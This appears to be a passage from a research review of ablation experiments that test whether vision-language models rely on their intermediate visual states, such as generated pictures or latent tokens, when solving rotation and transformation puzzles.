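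The random-vector test shows that WM-VLM needs some suitable state, but not how the model uses the state's content. A better test would insert the state for a different rotation and check whether the model picks the option showing that rotation. Zha and colleagues report three manipulations, but none of them does this.

A model can ignore its intermediate states even when they are visible images, just as other models ignore their latent tokens. Zha and colleagues trained a version of the model that generates pixels as its intermediate states. It scored 47.3% on the familiar 2D problems, about the same as the text-only model, and 49.3% when they replaced its images with blank white ones.

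### Generating pictures

Other models do depend on the pictures they draw. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VBVR-Pro*, built a set of 300 visual tasks, including mazes, puzzles and moving or rotating objects. They trained image and video models on 250 tasks and tested them on 100, half of which were not in the training set. Each final answer is a picture or video, and a program scores it from 0 to 1 by checking, for example, the positions and colors of the objects.

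Their best model for mixed text and pictures, a trained version of the open model SenseNova-U1, writes a step, draws the result, and continues from there. Xu and colleagues changed what it had just produced before letting it go on:

| Change to the intermediate steps | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.638 |
| Text removed | 0.533 |
| Text contradicted, such as "left" changed to "right" | 0.530 |
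| Picture covered in strong noise | 0.190 |
| Picture removed | 0.099 |

The intermediate pictures clearly affect the final result, and much more than the text does. But part of this effect may have little to do with reasoning, because the model has to draw its answer and normally draws each picture as a continuation of the previous one. Without the previous picture, it may fail to reproduce the scene even if it correctly represents where everything should go. Xu and colleagues say that replacing an intermediate picture can change the final answer in a predictable way. This is stronger evidence that the pictures contribute to reasoning than a drop in score, because disrupting the drawing process alone would not produce a particular new answer.

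Their training experiments better show how much the intermediate pictures help. A version of SenseNova-U1 trained to draw only a single picture scored 0.527, far more than the 0.099 of the normal version with its intermediate pictures removed. Drawing several pictures instead of one therefore raised the score by about 0.11. The contrast is similar but smaller for text. A version trained with meaningless placeholders in place of the written steps scored 0.629, almost as much as the normal version, although removing the normal version's text lowers its score by 0.105. Removing a state from a model that has learned to rely on it can thus lower the score far more than never training the model to produce that state.

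Intermediate pictures can also be wrong even when a model relies on them. In one example, the model that draws separate pictures failed to rotate a block by 180°, while a video model trained on the same tasks produced a coherent series of states and the right result. Xu and colleagues found that video models had an advantage on transformation tasks, perhaps because each frame differs only slightly from the last.

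### What ordinary VLMs do internally

WM-VLM and the trained SenseNova-U1 show that a model can learn to produce a visual state and continue from it, but they provide little evidence about whether an ordinary VLM does something similar in its activations. Before any training on the task, Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 22.0% of the familiar 2D rotation problems right, slightly below chance. WM-VLM was then given a new branch and trained on thousands of examples with the correct intermediate states. For roughly the first 25,000 steps of training the branch, it did no better than the text-only model, and then its accuracy rose sharply. The most natural explanation is that it learned to form these states during training, although the original model might have had some trace of them that it couldn't use.

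The negative results don't carry over to ordinary VLMs either. When Monet's answer doesn't depend on its latent tokens, the model must compute it some other way, possibly by forming a rotated F at the instruction tokens. The replacements would not affect a state there. The probes of Zhang and colleagues show that the answer can be decoded by the time the model gives it, but they don't show what the model computed before then.

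Researchers could at least test whether an ordinary VLM can use intermediate states it is given. They could show it program-drawn pictures of the F after each operation, like those Lin generated for StateSight-Steps. If one picture showed the wrong state, a model that was using the pictures should apply the remaining operations to that state. Comparing the model's answers with and without the pictures would help distinguish problems with applying a rule to a visible state from problems with holding the result in activations for the next step.
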